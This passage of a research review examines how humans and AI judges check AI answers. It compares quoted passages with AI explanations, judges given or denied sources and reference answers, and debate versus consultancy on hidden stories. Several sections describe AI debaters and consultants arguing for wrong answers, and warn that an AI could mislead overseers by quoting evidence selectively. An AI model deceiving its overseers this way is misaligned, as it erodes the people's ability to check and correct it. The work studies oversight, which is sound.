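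Routing still worked, reaching 90.3% with unaided people and 90.5% with people who saw the quotations. These two groups worked at the same time, so comparing them is fairer than comparing 89.3% with 91.3%, and the result suggests that practice accounts for much of the two-point gain. The evidence for the benefit to beginners is stronger, because the groups in the ten-way comparison also worked at the same time.

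Perhaps practice taught people where to look and which sources to believe, so they no longer needed the AI to select evidence for them. The study can't confirm this, but it does show that help that suits judges at one point may be useless to them a few months later. A better AI rater would change the balance again, because people would beat it on fewer sentences.

### Passages against explanations

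An earlier experiment found the same pattern with weaker AI. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) gave 80 online workers claims from a game in which players use Wikipedia to write statements that will fool other players. One group read the ten Wikipedia paragraphs that a search program ranked as most relevant. Another read an explanation that ChatGPT, running GPT-3.5, had written from the same ten paragraphs. The main difference was therefore whether the workers or the AI drew the conclusion.

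People with no help were right 59% of the time, those with passages 73% and those with ChatGPT's explanations 74%. The explanations also cut the time per claim from about two and a half minutes to one. But when ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanations were right only 35% of the time, compared with 49% for people with no help. ChatGPT's own verdicts were right 78% of the time, so its readers would have done better by always copying them. Each group had only 16 people, so these figures are rough.

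Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at the Australian research agency CSIRO, asked 162 people to check details that an AI had extracted from news articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place. Three in ten details were wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the wording of the detail, and a third group read an AI's explanation.

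People worked fastest with the explanations, taking 25 seconds per detail, compared with 33 with the paragraphs and 46 with the full article. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly, at 80.8% with explanations, 83.1% with paragraphs and 85.7% with the article. However, people with explanations accepted 86.5% of the details when only 70% were correct. Together, these figures imply that they caught about 40% of the wrong details, compared with about 81% for people with paragraphs and 74% for people with the full article.

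The experiment probably exaggerates the harm of an honest explanation, because it misled participants about the explanations they were given. Participants read that a different AI would check each answer and explain why it thought the answer was correct or not. The researchers had actually told that AI to justify the answer, although it sometimes objected anyway.

Put side by side, the experiments show a similar trade-off:

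| Experiment | AI right: passages (%) | AI right: explanation (%) | AI wrong: passages (%) | AI wrong: explanation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues | 79 | 87 | 54 | 35 |
| Jain and colleagues, doubtful sentences | 79 | 86 | 64 | About 45 |
| Irons and colleagues (implied) | 84 | 98 | 81 | 40 |

Whether an explanation helps more than passages depends on how often the AI is right. In Si and colleagues' experiment, fact-checkers given the explanation scored 8 points higher than those given passages when the AI was right, and 19 points lower when it was wrong. The two kinds of help would be equally useful if the AI were right 19 times in 27, or about 70% of the time. The same calculation gives about 74% for each of the other experiments, though such close agreement must be partly luck. Results from another group in Si and colleagues' experiment, which saw both passages and explanation,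 would put the break-even point at about 58%.

Still, the calculation helps explain Jain and colleagues' results. On the doubtful sentences, their AI was right only 60.5% of the time, so explanations were a poor aid. On the sentences where the AI was right 92% of the time, an explanation might well have worked better than quotations, but accepting the AI's verdict without human review would have worked better than either. Explanations therefore seem most useful where a human judge has least to add. If the judge's purpose is to catch false positives, the figures for cases where the AI is wrong matter most, and in those cases the passages do better in every row.

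### Which errors a reader can catch

A passage gives the judge missing knowledge but leaves the inference to them, whereas an explanation supplies both the knowledge and the inference, so a judge who accepts its conclusion doesn't need to work it out. Irons and colleagues connect this with older research on automation, which found that machines that gather information usually help people, but those that also recommend a decision leave people less able to notice errors.

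Because an explanation shows the reasoning behind an answer, readers can sometimes spot a mistake in it. In an experiment in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), one AI answer wrongly stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. A reader can see without outside knowledge that this is about half. People agreed with 70% of the wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves, compared with 83% of those with consistent explanations. When Si and colleagues' participants overruled a wrong explanation, it was most often because they had spotted a contradiction.

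Readers cannot identify an invented fact from the AI's explanations alone. Si and colleagues' set included the false claim that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in history for wins. ChatGPT repeated that he was third when asked to argue for the claim, but correctly said he was fifth when asked to argue against it. A reader who saw both arguments but not the passage could tell that one of them was wrong, but had to guess which.

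That limits how much two-sided explanations can help a judge who lacks the facts. People who read both arguments were 56% accurate on the claims ChatGPT had originally got wrong, compared with 35% for people who read a single explanation. But they were less accurate on the claims ChatGPT had got right, at 73% compared with 87%. People who read the passages did about as well as those who read both arguments on the claims ChatGPT had got wrong, and slightly better on the claims it had got right.

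Explanations may do less harm if the evidence is easy to reach. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, showed 208 people an AI's verdicts on eight claims, half of them wrong, with two source documents a click away on the same screen. People who saw no explanation accepted the wrong verdicts 36% of the time, compared with 39% for those who saw an explanation of the verdict and 32% for those who saw an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain. These differences could be due to chance. The explanations referred to particular parts of the documents, which may have made them easier to check.

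This is good evidence against the view that explanations always cause over-reliance. But everyone in the experiment saw the AI's verdict, so it can't show how people would have done with the documents alone. The explanations also made people read less: 83% of people opened every document when they had no explanation, but only 55% to 57% did when they had one. They also had only two documents to read, whereas Si and colleagues' participants had ten passages averaging 188 words. In that experiment, people given both the passages and an explanation were right on only 43% of the claims ChatGPT got wrong, against 54% for people given only the passages, though with such small groups this too could be chance.

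Links to outside pages are a weaker form of evidence because most people don't open them. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, 189 of 308 participants never clicked on a source. Sources still reduced agreement with wrong answers from 78% to 68% when there was no explanation. When participants saw both sources and an explanation, agreement was 77%. Even when people opened a source, they got the right answer on only 37% of the questions the AI had got wrong. That figure is low partly because the researchers chose hard questions on which the wrong answer tended to look more plausible.

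### When searching fails

Search results sometimes leave out evidence that a fact-checker needs. For nearly a fifth of Si and colleagues' claims, the ten paragraphs lacked at least one sentence needed for the verdict, and people did much worse on these claims. One false claim was that the Bee Gees had toured eleven times. A participant found only a couple of tours in the paragraphs but still judged it true. Selected passages are especially poor evidence that a list is complete or a summary is fair. Irons and colleagues found little difference between their groups on simple details such as a location, but on lists and summaries, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than people with explanations. People with the full article also seemed more accurate than people with three paragraphs, though that result was less certain. People with paragraphs tended to reject correct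 lists and summaries, perhaps because they couldn't find support for every part.

The AI's choice of passages can also mislead. Jain and colleagues' software guaranteed that each quotation came from the web page, but an accurate quotation can still be unrepresentative. Their AI had no reason to deceive anyone, but Warren and colleagues warn that an AI could push a false conclusion by quoting evidence selectively or out of context, and that people would find this harder to notice in longer documents. A judge who reads only what the AI has selected may reason well and still be wrong because they haven't seen the rest of the evidence.

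When sources conflict, the judge also has to know which to believe. Warren and colleagues had removed the names of the sources from their documents, and participants tried to judge each source's reliability from the document's format and language. Some took statistics as a sign of credibility. People who search for themselves have the names, but that may not be enough. *Online Searches to Evaluate Misinformation Can Increase its Perceived Veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) found that searching online about false news stories increased belief in them by about 20%. The effect was concentrated among people whose search engines returned low-quality results.

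Fact-checking is hardest when an accurate source is available but takes expertise to use. In their second study, Recchia and colleagues gave 106 freelancers 48 two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban. Participants first estimated how likely each option was to be right. They then read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, knowing that such answers were usually but not always right, and spent about 20 minutes per question researching online. GPT-4 answered 75% of the questions correctly. Half the participants also received a list, written by GPT-4, of things to look up to help them check its answer. For one translation question, the list included whether a particular Lojban word meant crying or screaming.

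After their research, participants scored 74% without the list and 73% with it. Experts had judged only about 40% of the suggestions likely to lead a non-expert to useful information, so the list may have taken time from better searches. More worryingly, online research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. This also happened in the second wave of the study, where participants earned $15 for each correct answer. Their confidence rose less when GPT-4 was wrong than when it was right, so the research helped somewhat, but it seldom led them to reject a wrong answer.

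Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias. Most wrong answers contain some true statements, and a person who looks these up and confirms them may come to trust the conclusion as well. Results from a second group, of only ten people, give this explanation some support. They researched the same questions without seeing GPT-4's answers and averaged 73%, while GPT-4 scored 75%. A person who used web research and GPT-4's answers to check each other should be able to beat both scores. The participants who could do this scored no higher, which suggests that they mostly looked for support for the answer they had already read.

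Missing expertise probably contributed too. A non-lawyer can find a rule of evidence in a few minutes, but may not know which exceptions apply or how courts interpret its terms. People using web search to answer graduate science questions have the same difficulty. Yet two of the ten people working without GPT-4 scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 who saw its answers, while two others scored only 50% and 58%. Most of the facts could evidently be found, at least by someone who knew how to search for them and interpret them.

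## AI judges shown the source or a reference answer

An AI judge carries nothing over from one run to the next, unlike the people in the Google DeepMind experiments, who improved with practice. Researchers can therefore have the same judge assess the same answer with and without the source, and attribute any difference in its judgments beyond random variation to the source.

### The same judge with and without the source

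Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, varied what AI judges could see on seven public benchmarks. Their "blind" judge read the answer under review, and sometimes the question. Their "informed" judge also read the material the answer had to be consistent with, such as a news article. In one case, a user had asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and a chatbot replied that the passages it had retrieved did not include the cost. The blind judge found nothing wrong in three runs. When shown the passages, the same judge pointed out that one gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

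The researchers compared three judges, the most expensive of which cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest. One test used answers whose errors human annotators had marked. The scores below are F1, which combines the share of real errors a judge found with the share of its reported errors that were real. A perfect judge would score 1.

| Judge | Without the source | With the source |
|---|---|---|
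| Gemini 2.5 Flash (cheapest) | 0.193 | 0.336 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.185 | 0.379 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (dearest) | 0.217 | 0.476 |

The cheapest judge with the source beat the most expensive judge without it. The choice of judge made little difference without the source but a good deal with it, as one would expect if the judges without the source had a knowledge gap. On a second test, of 1,100 separate claims, the choice of judge hardly mattered in either condition. All three judges scored between 56.5% and 58.7% without the source and between 77.5% and 79.5% with it. These figures are balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty items a judge flags and the share of sound items it doesn't flag, so guessing would score 50%.

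Looking for contradictions had helped some people catch GPT-3.5's mistakes, but it did not make up for lacking the source. When the researchers added a check for contradictions within each answer, the share of errors the blind judge found fell from 65% to 30%. The answers were internally consistent, even though they contradicted their sources.

Without the source, judges were sometimes too strict rather than too lenient. On news summaries, the judge that wasn't shown the article flagged 93% of the faulty sentences but also 80% of the correct ones. With the article, it flagged slightly fewer of the faulty sentences and only 31% of the correct ones, so the article mainly helped by reducing false alarms.

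In another test, a judge shown only the three sentences nearest each claim, about 11% of the text, found almost as many errors as it did with the full source (90.8% against 92.7%), with slightly more false alarms. Human fact-checkers benefited similarly from selected quotations. On summaries of long documents, by contrast, the full source raised balanced accuracy only from 68.9% to 70.0%. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the judge could not use a source that long. Asking it to restate the source first made its judgments worse.

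The study comes from a company, Hosho. Its theory predicted the results poorly, since only 32 of the 81 predictions that the researchers recorded in advance and tested came out as strongly as they had specified. The gap between blind and informed judges was among the predictions that held up. But the benchmarks consist largely of answers whose errors can be found only by checking the source, so access to it should matter most there. For errors visible in the answer itself, the source did not help on average.

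### Acting on a blind judge's complaints

Many AI systems revise their answers in response to a judge's comments. Kumar and colleagues tested what happens when the judge lacks the relevant material, using instructions whose requirements, such as length or format, a program could check. Two fairly small models met 84% of the requirements in their first attempts. After one revision based on comments from the blind judge, which lacked the material, they met only 70%. They met 87% when they revised without comments, and 88% when they used comments from the informed judge, which had the material.

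With the blind judge's comments, the models fixed 90 failures, about as many as the 98 they fixed without any comments. But they also broke 331 requirements that they had already met, compared with 56 without comments. The judge had wrongly complained about 185 of the 331, and the other 146 broke as a side effect of edits meant to fix something else. On a smaller set of responses, the share of requirements met fell from 85% to 73% after one round, then to 71% and 68% after the next two.

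This blind judge saw neither the instruction nor the list of requirements, whereas most real judges see at least one of them. In a more realistic follow-up, the judge saw the user's request but not the formal requirements, and its comments still lowered the share of requirements met by 8 percentage points. On factual questions, where the judge saw the question but not the supporting text, correct answers fell from 77% to 73%. Revision without comments also lowered them, to 74%, so the comments themselves may have done little harm there.

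On arithmetic problems, a judge can fail even when it is shown the source. The informed judge saw the whole problem and needed no outside facts, but when Gemini 2.5 Flash was the judge, its comments led the model to fix 23 solutions and break 29. Claude Haiku 4.5's comments on the same problems raised the share of correct solutions by about 6 percentage points, so Gemini's failure looks like a reasoning limit. Haiku's comments did not help when it judged without the problem statement.

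### One right answer or many

A reference answer is a correct answer given to the judge to compare with the one under review. It can make up for both missing knowledge and limited reasoning, because the judge doesn't have to work out the answer itself. *ODSA* (2026), for example, uses a small, cheap model to grade answers to expert-written questions that leading models often get wrong. The grader only needs to decide whether a final answer matches the correct one it was given.

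Kumar and colleagues tested references on two kinds of task and got opposite results:

| Shown with the answer | News summaries, balanced accuracy (%) | Single-answer questions, balanced accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither source nor reference | 56.5 | 64.5 |
| Reference only | 55.2 | 91.9 |
| Source only | 76.9 | 85.2 |
| Source and reference | 61.8 | About 90 |

If a question has one correct answer, an answer that disagrees with the reference is wrong. But two good summaries of an article can include different facts, so a judge that relies on a reference summary will call a sentence unsupported if it is true to the article but missing from the reference. When the judge was given the reference summary along with the article, the share of correct sentences it flagged rose from 31% to 70%.

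Oddly, the judge did not fall back on the article, which it still had. Kumar and colleagues suggest that it compared the two short summaries instead because this is easier than finding the right passage in an article, but they did not test this explanation. The results come from one judge and one benchmark of each kind, though three runs gave nearly the same figures. The reference was also bound to help somewhat on single-answer questions, because a correct answer there repeats the reference.

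### When the judge disagrees with the reference

A judge may also be given a reference and not follow it. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) took questions from four datasets and replaced each correct reference with a wrong one. One question asked for Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, and its reference changed from Shere Khan to Bing Russell. The researchers prepared one candidate answer to match each reference, then had thirteen AI judges grade all four pairings of answer and reference. They instructed the judges to grade against the reference, so the right verdict on "Bing Russell" was "correct" whenever the reference also named him.

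On science questions with randomly chosen wrong references, GPT-4o's accuracy at grading against the reference fell from 98.5% to 49.8%. Most of the loss came from rejecting false answers that matched the false reference; it accepted only 14% of them. Qwen-2.5-72B more often made the opposite mistake, approving about 77% of true answers that contradicted the reference.

The pattern of errors suggests that the judges relied on what they had learned in training. They followed the reference less when it named a famous person than when it named an obscure one, and more when the question concerned facts that change quickly. Telling GPT-4o to use only the reference reduced its loss on the science questions from 48.7 points to 34.1, while asking it to reason step by step increased the loss to 66.2. In all 50 cases reviewed in which step-by-step reasoning had turned a right verdict into a wrong one,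 GPT-4o had cited its own knowledge to overrule the reference.

Lee and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation of AI judges, but their results for newer models are more encouraging. GPT-5 never lost more than 2.8 points. On the science questions, the version of Qwen-3-30B that reasons before answering lost 13.8 points, while the ordinary version lost 49.3.

Another of their comparisons suggests that judges do accept some corrections. The researchers picked questions on which a judge's own answer differed from the original reference and made the judge's answer the new reference. Accuracy was nearly the same with either reference. The researchers take this as evidence that judges grade reliably when the reference agrees with their beliefs. But judges apparently followed the original reference about as well, even though it contradicted their beliefs. A judge that gets a question wrong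 may hold that belief weakly, whereas the worst failures came when the references were false and the judges were confident in the correct answer.

A judge may therefore be given a fact and not use it. Overruling a reference is sometimes right, since some benchmarks contain wrong answer keys and a judge that catches them is useful. It is harmful when a judge confidently overrules a correct reference, a case that the swapped references imitate but don't directly test. Search raises the same problem. *Beyond Output Correctness* (2026) gives a judge a search tool so that it relies less on memory when checking technical claims, but this helps only if the judge accepts what it finds.

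### Knowledge questions and reasoning questions

If the two causes of failure are distinct, extra reasoning should help judges more on some subjects than on others. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) allows a rough comparison. It uses difficult questions that GPT-4o got right on some attempts and wrong on others. Each item pairs a right answer with a wrong one, and the judge must pick the right one. There are 154 pairs on knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on mathematics and 42 on coding.

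The judge sees each pair twice, with the order reversed, and contradictory choices count as wrong. A judge that tossed a coin each time would therefore score 25%, not the 50% that Tan and colleagues describe as random guessing. The table shows some of the original scores and adds a small judge from *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

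| Judge | Knowledge (%) | Reasoning (%) | Mathematics (%) | Coding (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.7 | 54.1 | 75.0 | 59.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 59.1 | 82.7 | 80.4 | 92.9 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 63.0 | 69.4 | 83.9 | 83.3 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 67.5 | 89.8 | 87.5 | 100.0 |
| Small judge trained to use tools | 60.8 | 74.2 | 81.8 | 82.9 |

Comparing the two o3-mini rows approximates one half of the test for telling the causes apart, because the same model reasons more but gets no new facts. The extra effort corrected a net 20 of the 98 reasoning verdicts but only 7 of the 154 knowledge verdicts, and the knowledge score was slightly lower at medium effort than at low effort. A knowledge gap would produce this pattern.

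JudgeBench does not include the other half of the test, which would give the judge the relevant facts without extra effort. Its labels are also imprecise. The pairs labeled as knowledge come from college-level exams in subjects such as physics, chemistry and law, where many questions require calculation. In an example from the paper, both answers use the correct formula for the capacity of a noisy communication channel. The wrong one uses the total output power as the signal power, even though that total includes noise, and a judge that knew the formula could still miss the error.

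A model's accuracy as a judge also seems related to its ability to solve the questions itself. GPT-4o was about as accurate at judging the pairs (56.6%) as at solving the questions (54.6%). Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64.3% on pairs written by GPT-4o but 44.8% on its own pairs. Whatever leads a model to a wrong answer may also stop it from recognising the error.

Overall scores on JudgeBench have risen since the original paper, where the best judge scored 80.9%. Wizwand's leaderboard, *LLM-as-a-Judge on JudgeBench*, lists DeepSeek-V3 at 84.2% in January 2026. Some of the rise may reflect different prompts or scoring, since the leaderboard also lists DeepSeek-R1 at 80.5%, up from 73.1% in the paper. These totals don't show whether knowledge is still the weakest category.

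Newer models still make errors when reasoning is the main task. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) asked models to find flawed steps in written reasoning, with effort set to high. GPT-5.4 did best. Claude Opus 4.6 missed more than a third of the flaws, but most of those it reported were real.

Giving judges expert knowledge may change which category is hardest for them. In *ProfBench* (2025), judges mark professional work against detailed criteria. GPT-4.1 scored 79.8% on criteria about extracting information and 74.4% on those about reasoning. The criteria state what a good answer should contain, which may supply much of the knowledge the judge would otherwise lack.

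### How far the results apply to people

Like an AI judge, a human who sees only the reply about building costs must give the same verdict whether or not the passages contain a price, unless they know the answer from elsewhere.

The size and direction of the errors may not carry over to people. Kumar and colleagues' blind AI judges reported too many defects, whereas people checking AI answers have tended to accept too much. The method may partly explain the difference, because Kumar and colleagues asked the judges to list defects and, in some tests, combined the lists from three runs.

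AI judges also read faster than people. When the true source was mixed with ten irrelevant documents, an AI judge still found 87% of errors, down from 92%. Selecting the relevant passage probably matters more for human fact-checkers, who gained little from unsorted search results.

Lee and colleagues did not test whether people resist a reference they believe is false. Tan and colleagues do not report human scores on JudgeBench, although they argue that its pairs are too difficult for crowd workers to judge reliably in limited time. The models' low knowledge scores depend on what they learned in training, and a chemist might do best on the chemistry pairs and worst on the logic puzzles.

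## Debates over a story the judge cannot read or has no time to read

Researchers can handicap a human judge much as they do an AI judge, by withholding the source or limiting the time to read it. Between 2022 and 2024, several teams did this in debates about stories from QuALITY, the reading test that Bowman and colleagues used in their timed trial with a chatbot. Most of the stories are science fiction. In each debate, one side defended the right answer and the other defended a tempting wrong one, so a judge who guessed would be right half the time.

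Debate did not help judges who had a little time with the story, but it seemed to help a great deal when judges never saw the story. The experiments also differed in who debated, who judged and what the researchers compared debate with, so how much the judges knew about the story may not explain the difference in results.

### Ninety seconds with the story

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 freelance writers to read the stories. For each question, a writer argued for one assigned answer in up to 500 characters and supported it with one to three short quotations, or snippets. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer, and the bonus was five times as large if that answer was wrong.

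The judges were 194 online workers, who had 90 seconds to read or search the full story. Some had only the story, some also had the snippets from both sides, and some had the story, the snippets and the arguments. Clicking a snippet took the worker to its place in the story.

Snippets made workers more accurate, but adding arguments to the snippets did not improve accuracy further. On about half the questions, the wrong answer had fooled hurried readers and was the one careful readers found most tempting. Workers got these questions right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with snippets, and 71.7% with snippets and arguments. The three conditions ranked in the same order on the other questions. Snippets also cut the median time from 69 seconds to 54.

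Of the 91 workers who answered a survey afterwards, those who said they read the snippets were significantly more accurate than those who said they didn't. Whether they read the arguments made no difference. Nearly a quarter had come to distrust the arguments and ignored them. That is a sensible response to being misled, but it meant they also missed whatever the honest writer had to say.

The time limit may not be the whole explanation. Most workers submitted an answer before the 90 seconds were up, and in pilot rounds, limits of 60 and 120 seconds gave similar results. Parrish and colleagues suspected the problem was that neither writer had seen the other's argument. If debate helps because debaters expose each other's errors, this experiment did not test that benefit.

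### Five minutes and a reply

*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added the replies missing from the first study. Ten new writers each attacked arguments from that study. One question asked what an alien ship's main concern was. The right answer was to deliver its passengers unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one was to deliver them unharmed to bounty hunters. The writer defending the wrong answer quoted the ship's worry that damaged passengers would displease its masters, and inferred that the masters must be bounty hunters. One of the new writers replied that the story never mentions bounty hunters.

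The researchers tried out 32 judges and kept the best 16. The judges had five minutes for each judgement, could consult the story and the snippets throughout, and could abstain. Abstaining was the better choice only if they were less than 60% sure under a weak incentive, or less than 75% sure under a strong one. The table shows the verdicts they gave before reading the replies.

| Incentive to abstain | Help shown | Correct (%) | Wrong (%) | Abstained (%) |
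|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Snippets | 74.8 | 17.1 | 8.0 |
| Weak | Snippets and arguments | 72.8 | 20.4 | 6.8 |
| Strong | Snippets | 63.3 | 13.7 | 23.0 |
| Strong | Snippets and arguments | 60.6 | 13.3 | 26.1 |

Adding replies changed little. Under the weak incentive, judges who saw arguments and replies were right 72.2% of the time, compared with 74.8% for judges who saw neither. When abstentions were excluded, arguments made no significant difference under either incentive. Raters who had read the stories gave the arguments and replies an average of more than 7 out of 10 and found that 85% to 90% of the replies addressed the argument they were meant to answer, so bad writing does not obviously explain these results.

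With 16 judges, the study could have missed a small benefit. It also had no condition without snippets, so every judge had the help that had worked the first time. Readers in the chatbot trial also had five minutes and gained 28 points, but they started with only the story. In Parrish and colleagues' study, the snippets already gave judges much of the help a debater could offer. A judge with the story open can search for "bounty" and settle the question in seconds.

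### A story the judge never sees

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) did not let the judge read the story. Nineteen people at New York University served as both debaters and judges, including twelve members of the university's debate team and six of the researchers. The researchers chose questions that most people had got wrong after 45 seconds with the story but everyone had got right with unlimited time, and dropped any that one or two sentences of the story could settle.

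At the start of a debate, the judge read the question and the two answers and gave each answer a starting probability. Both debaters then wrote opening statements without seeing each other's. After that, the judge and the debaters took turns, and the judge could ask questions, demand evidence or say what remained unclear. A debater's turn could run to 750 characters, of which up to 250 could be quotations from the story. The software highlighted quotations so the judge knew they were genuine. The average story had about 27,700 characters, so the two debaters together could quote at most 500 characters, or 1.8% of it, in each round.

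The judge decided when to stop. The score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability the judge finally gave to the right answer, minus 0.05 for each time the judge had chosen to continue. A judge who stops at the outset scores −1 by saying 50%, while one who says 90% scores −0.15 if right and −3.32 if wrong. The rule rewards honesty, since a judge who believes an answer is 70% likely gets the best average score by saying 70%. The penalty for continuing is mild. A well-calibrated judge at 90% improves their average score by continuing if another round will raise that figure to 92%. Judges received an hourly wage regardless of score and competed only for a place on a leaderboard.

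Debate was compared with consultancy, in which the consultant was assigned the wrong answer half the time. The consultant could write and quote twice as much as each debater, so the judge could see as much per round as in a debate.

| Condition | Sessions | Judge accuracy (%) | New quotation per round (characters) | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84 | 362 | −0.89 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74 | 402 | −1.24 |
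| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 78 | 127 | −1.20 |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 76 | 80 | 169 | −1.16 |

Judges of human debates came within about nine points of 92.5% accuracy, which Michael and colleagues took as a realistic ceiling because some questions are arguable. They needed 2.7 rounds on average, compared with 4.0 for consultancy, and saw only 3.5% of the story. In every other condition, the average judge would have scored better by saying 50% and stopping at once. The penalty for delay explains only about 0.2 of the average score of −1.24 for human consultancy, so judges there must also have been confidently wrong fairly often. Dishonest human consultants fooled these judges 40% of the time.

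The ten-point lead over consultancy is not very secure. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about 4% of the time, or nearly 5% after allowing for differences between judges. Also, the debates began in February 2023, but the team developed consultancy only in June, when the participants already had months of practice at judging debates.

When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, debate had no advantage over consultancy. GPT-4 quoted about a third as much new text per round as human debaters did, and 35% of what it quoted in debates was repetition. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer, but only 74% of the time when it defended the right one. Consultancy therefore looked safe partly because GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges.

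### AI debaters who argue better

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) kept the story hidden from the judge and improved the debaters. Their best debater, GPT-4-Turbo, was OpenAI's leading model at the time. It wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a second copy of the model, which had not seen the story, picked the most persuasive. Debates lasted three rounds, and each debate or consultancy had a 900-word limit. A program searched the story for each quotation and marked it as verified or unverified.

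| Judge | No help (%) | Consultancy (%) | Debate (%) | Judge reads the story (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 48 | 54 | 76 | 92.5 |
| People | 60 | 78 | 88 | At least 89 (estimate from other readers) |

The human figures for consultancy and debate come from 21 judges and 47 questions, with several judges per question. The 60% figure for people with no help comes from a separate test on 24 questions. As debaters became more persuasive, AI judges became more accurate, because this helped the side with the right answer more than the side with the wrong one. In consultancy, by contrast, a more persuasive consultant made the judge less accurate.

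Persuasiveness alone can't explain why these AI debates succeeded when Michael and colleagues' had not. In an early trial with human judges, Khan and colleagues used the same long-context version of GPT-4 without choosing among several drafts. Debate still beat consultancy, and judges of the debates were right at least 86% of the time. The model's instructions, the choice of questions or the fixed number of rounds may matter as much as the debater's raw ability.

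### Where the judges went wrong

Both teams reviewed the wrong verdicts and tagged each with one or more causes. The percentages below are shares of those wrong verdicts, and the categories match only approximately.

| Cause | Michael, consultancy | Michael, debate | Khan, consultancy | Khan, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge could not get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant | 52 | – | 74 | – |
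| Honest side used the evidence badly | 20 | 46 | 13 | 67 |
| Judge missed something clear | 20 | 38 | 11 | 25 |
| Judge stopped after one round | 8 | 25 | – | – |
| Debate was hard to follow | 4 | 4 | 1 | 9 |
| Answer needed a large inference beyond the text | 8 | 4 | 4 | 14 |
| Judge made an invalid leap of logic | – | – | 4 | 2 |

The percentages from Michael and colleagues' experiment are based on about 25 mistakes in each condition, so the 52% is about 13 cases. Khan and colleagues analyzed 161 mistakes and found a similar ranking.

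In a consultancy, an honest consultant and a dishonest one can look the same to the judge, because the honest one has no contrary evidence to show and the dishonest one withholds it. Some judges asked for longer extracts or for passages from parts of the story that the consultant had avoided, which occasionally worked.

The most common cause of error in debates was that the honest side failed to quote the line that would have won. Many of the other mistakes happened because judges missed a clear argument or stopped too soon. Very few came from a judge who had the evidence and reasoned badly from it. By the definitions used for judges in general, then, most of these errors were knowledge gaps that the debate had failed to close, along with a good deal of inattention. However, the researchers knew the right answers when they tagged the errors. Reading questions about short stories also seldom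 require a long chain of inference, so judges had few chances to make errors caused by limited reasoning.

### What else differed between the experiments

| | Parrish, first study | Parrish, second study | Michael | Khan, human judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's access to the story | 90 seconds | Five minutes | Quotations only | Quotations only |
| Debate compared with | Story and snippets | Story and snippets | One advocate | One advocate, or no help |
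| Debaters | Freelance writers | Freelance writers | Mostly trained debaters | GPT-4-Turbo |
| Exchange | One argument each | Argument and reply | As long as the judge wanted | Three rounds |
| Judge asks questions | No | No | Yes | In half the conditions |
| Judges | 194 online workers | Best 16 of 32 | The debaters themselves | 21 of 30, after training |

Michael and colleagues credited their better result to longer debates, questions from the judge and a wider gap between what the judge and the debaters knew. Later evidence counts against the first two explanations. In Khan and colleagues' study, human judges did equally well whether they questioned the debaters or only read a finished transcript. The AI judges did best after one or two rounds, and the weaker ones got worse with more rounds.

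Judge selection doesn't explain much either, because Parrish and colleagues picked the best judges for their second study and still found no benefit from debate. Debater skill is harder to rule out, because writers who scored 7 out of 10 for doing the best they could with a short argument may still be less skilled than a competitive debater who has to defend a position over many rounds.

The choice of comparison probably matters most. Parrish and colleagues tested whether arguments add anything to a story and a set of well-chosen quotations, while Michael and colleagues compared debate between two advocates with consultancy, in which a single advocate lies half the time. Consultancy is easier to beat, since a dishonest consultant can make the judge less accurate than they would be with neutral help. Debate might have beaten it under a 90-second limit too. Nobody in Michael and colleagues'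 experiment judged from the debaters' quotations alone, so the 84% doesn't show whether the arguments helped.

The judges' starting points also differed. Parrish and colleagues' workers were right about 68% of the time before anyone helped them. In the hidden-story debates, 91% of judges' starting probabilities lay between 45% and 55%, which left far more room for improvement. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, a 2026 study, stresses that researchers need to know what judges believed beforehand to separate the effect of a debate from what the judges already knew. Khan and colleagues' human judges scored 60% from the wording of the questions alone, so the debates do not account for all of their 88%. The stories are freely available online, so AI judges may also have seen them in training, though GPT-4-Turbo's unaided 48% suggests that it could not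 use any memory of them.

The cleanest experiment would show the same debates to judges who cannot read the story and to judges who have 90 seconds, five minutes or unlimited time to read it, but none of these teams ran that experiment.

### Debate as a way of finding quotations

Debate over a hidden story may help mainly because it shows the judge the relevant lines, which would reconcile the results. Quotations should then provide most of the benefit, replies should add little, and arguments should barely help a judge who already has both the story and the quotations, as Parrish and colleagues found.

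In the snippet condition, workers saw snippets that writers on opposite sides had chosen to help their own side win, so they were in effect watching a debate without the arguments. The snippets raised accuracy by about five points, and adding the arguments did not raise it further.

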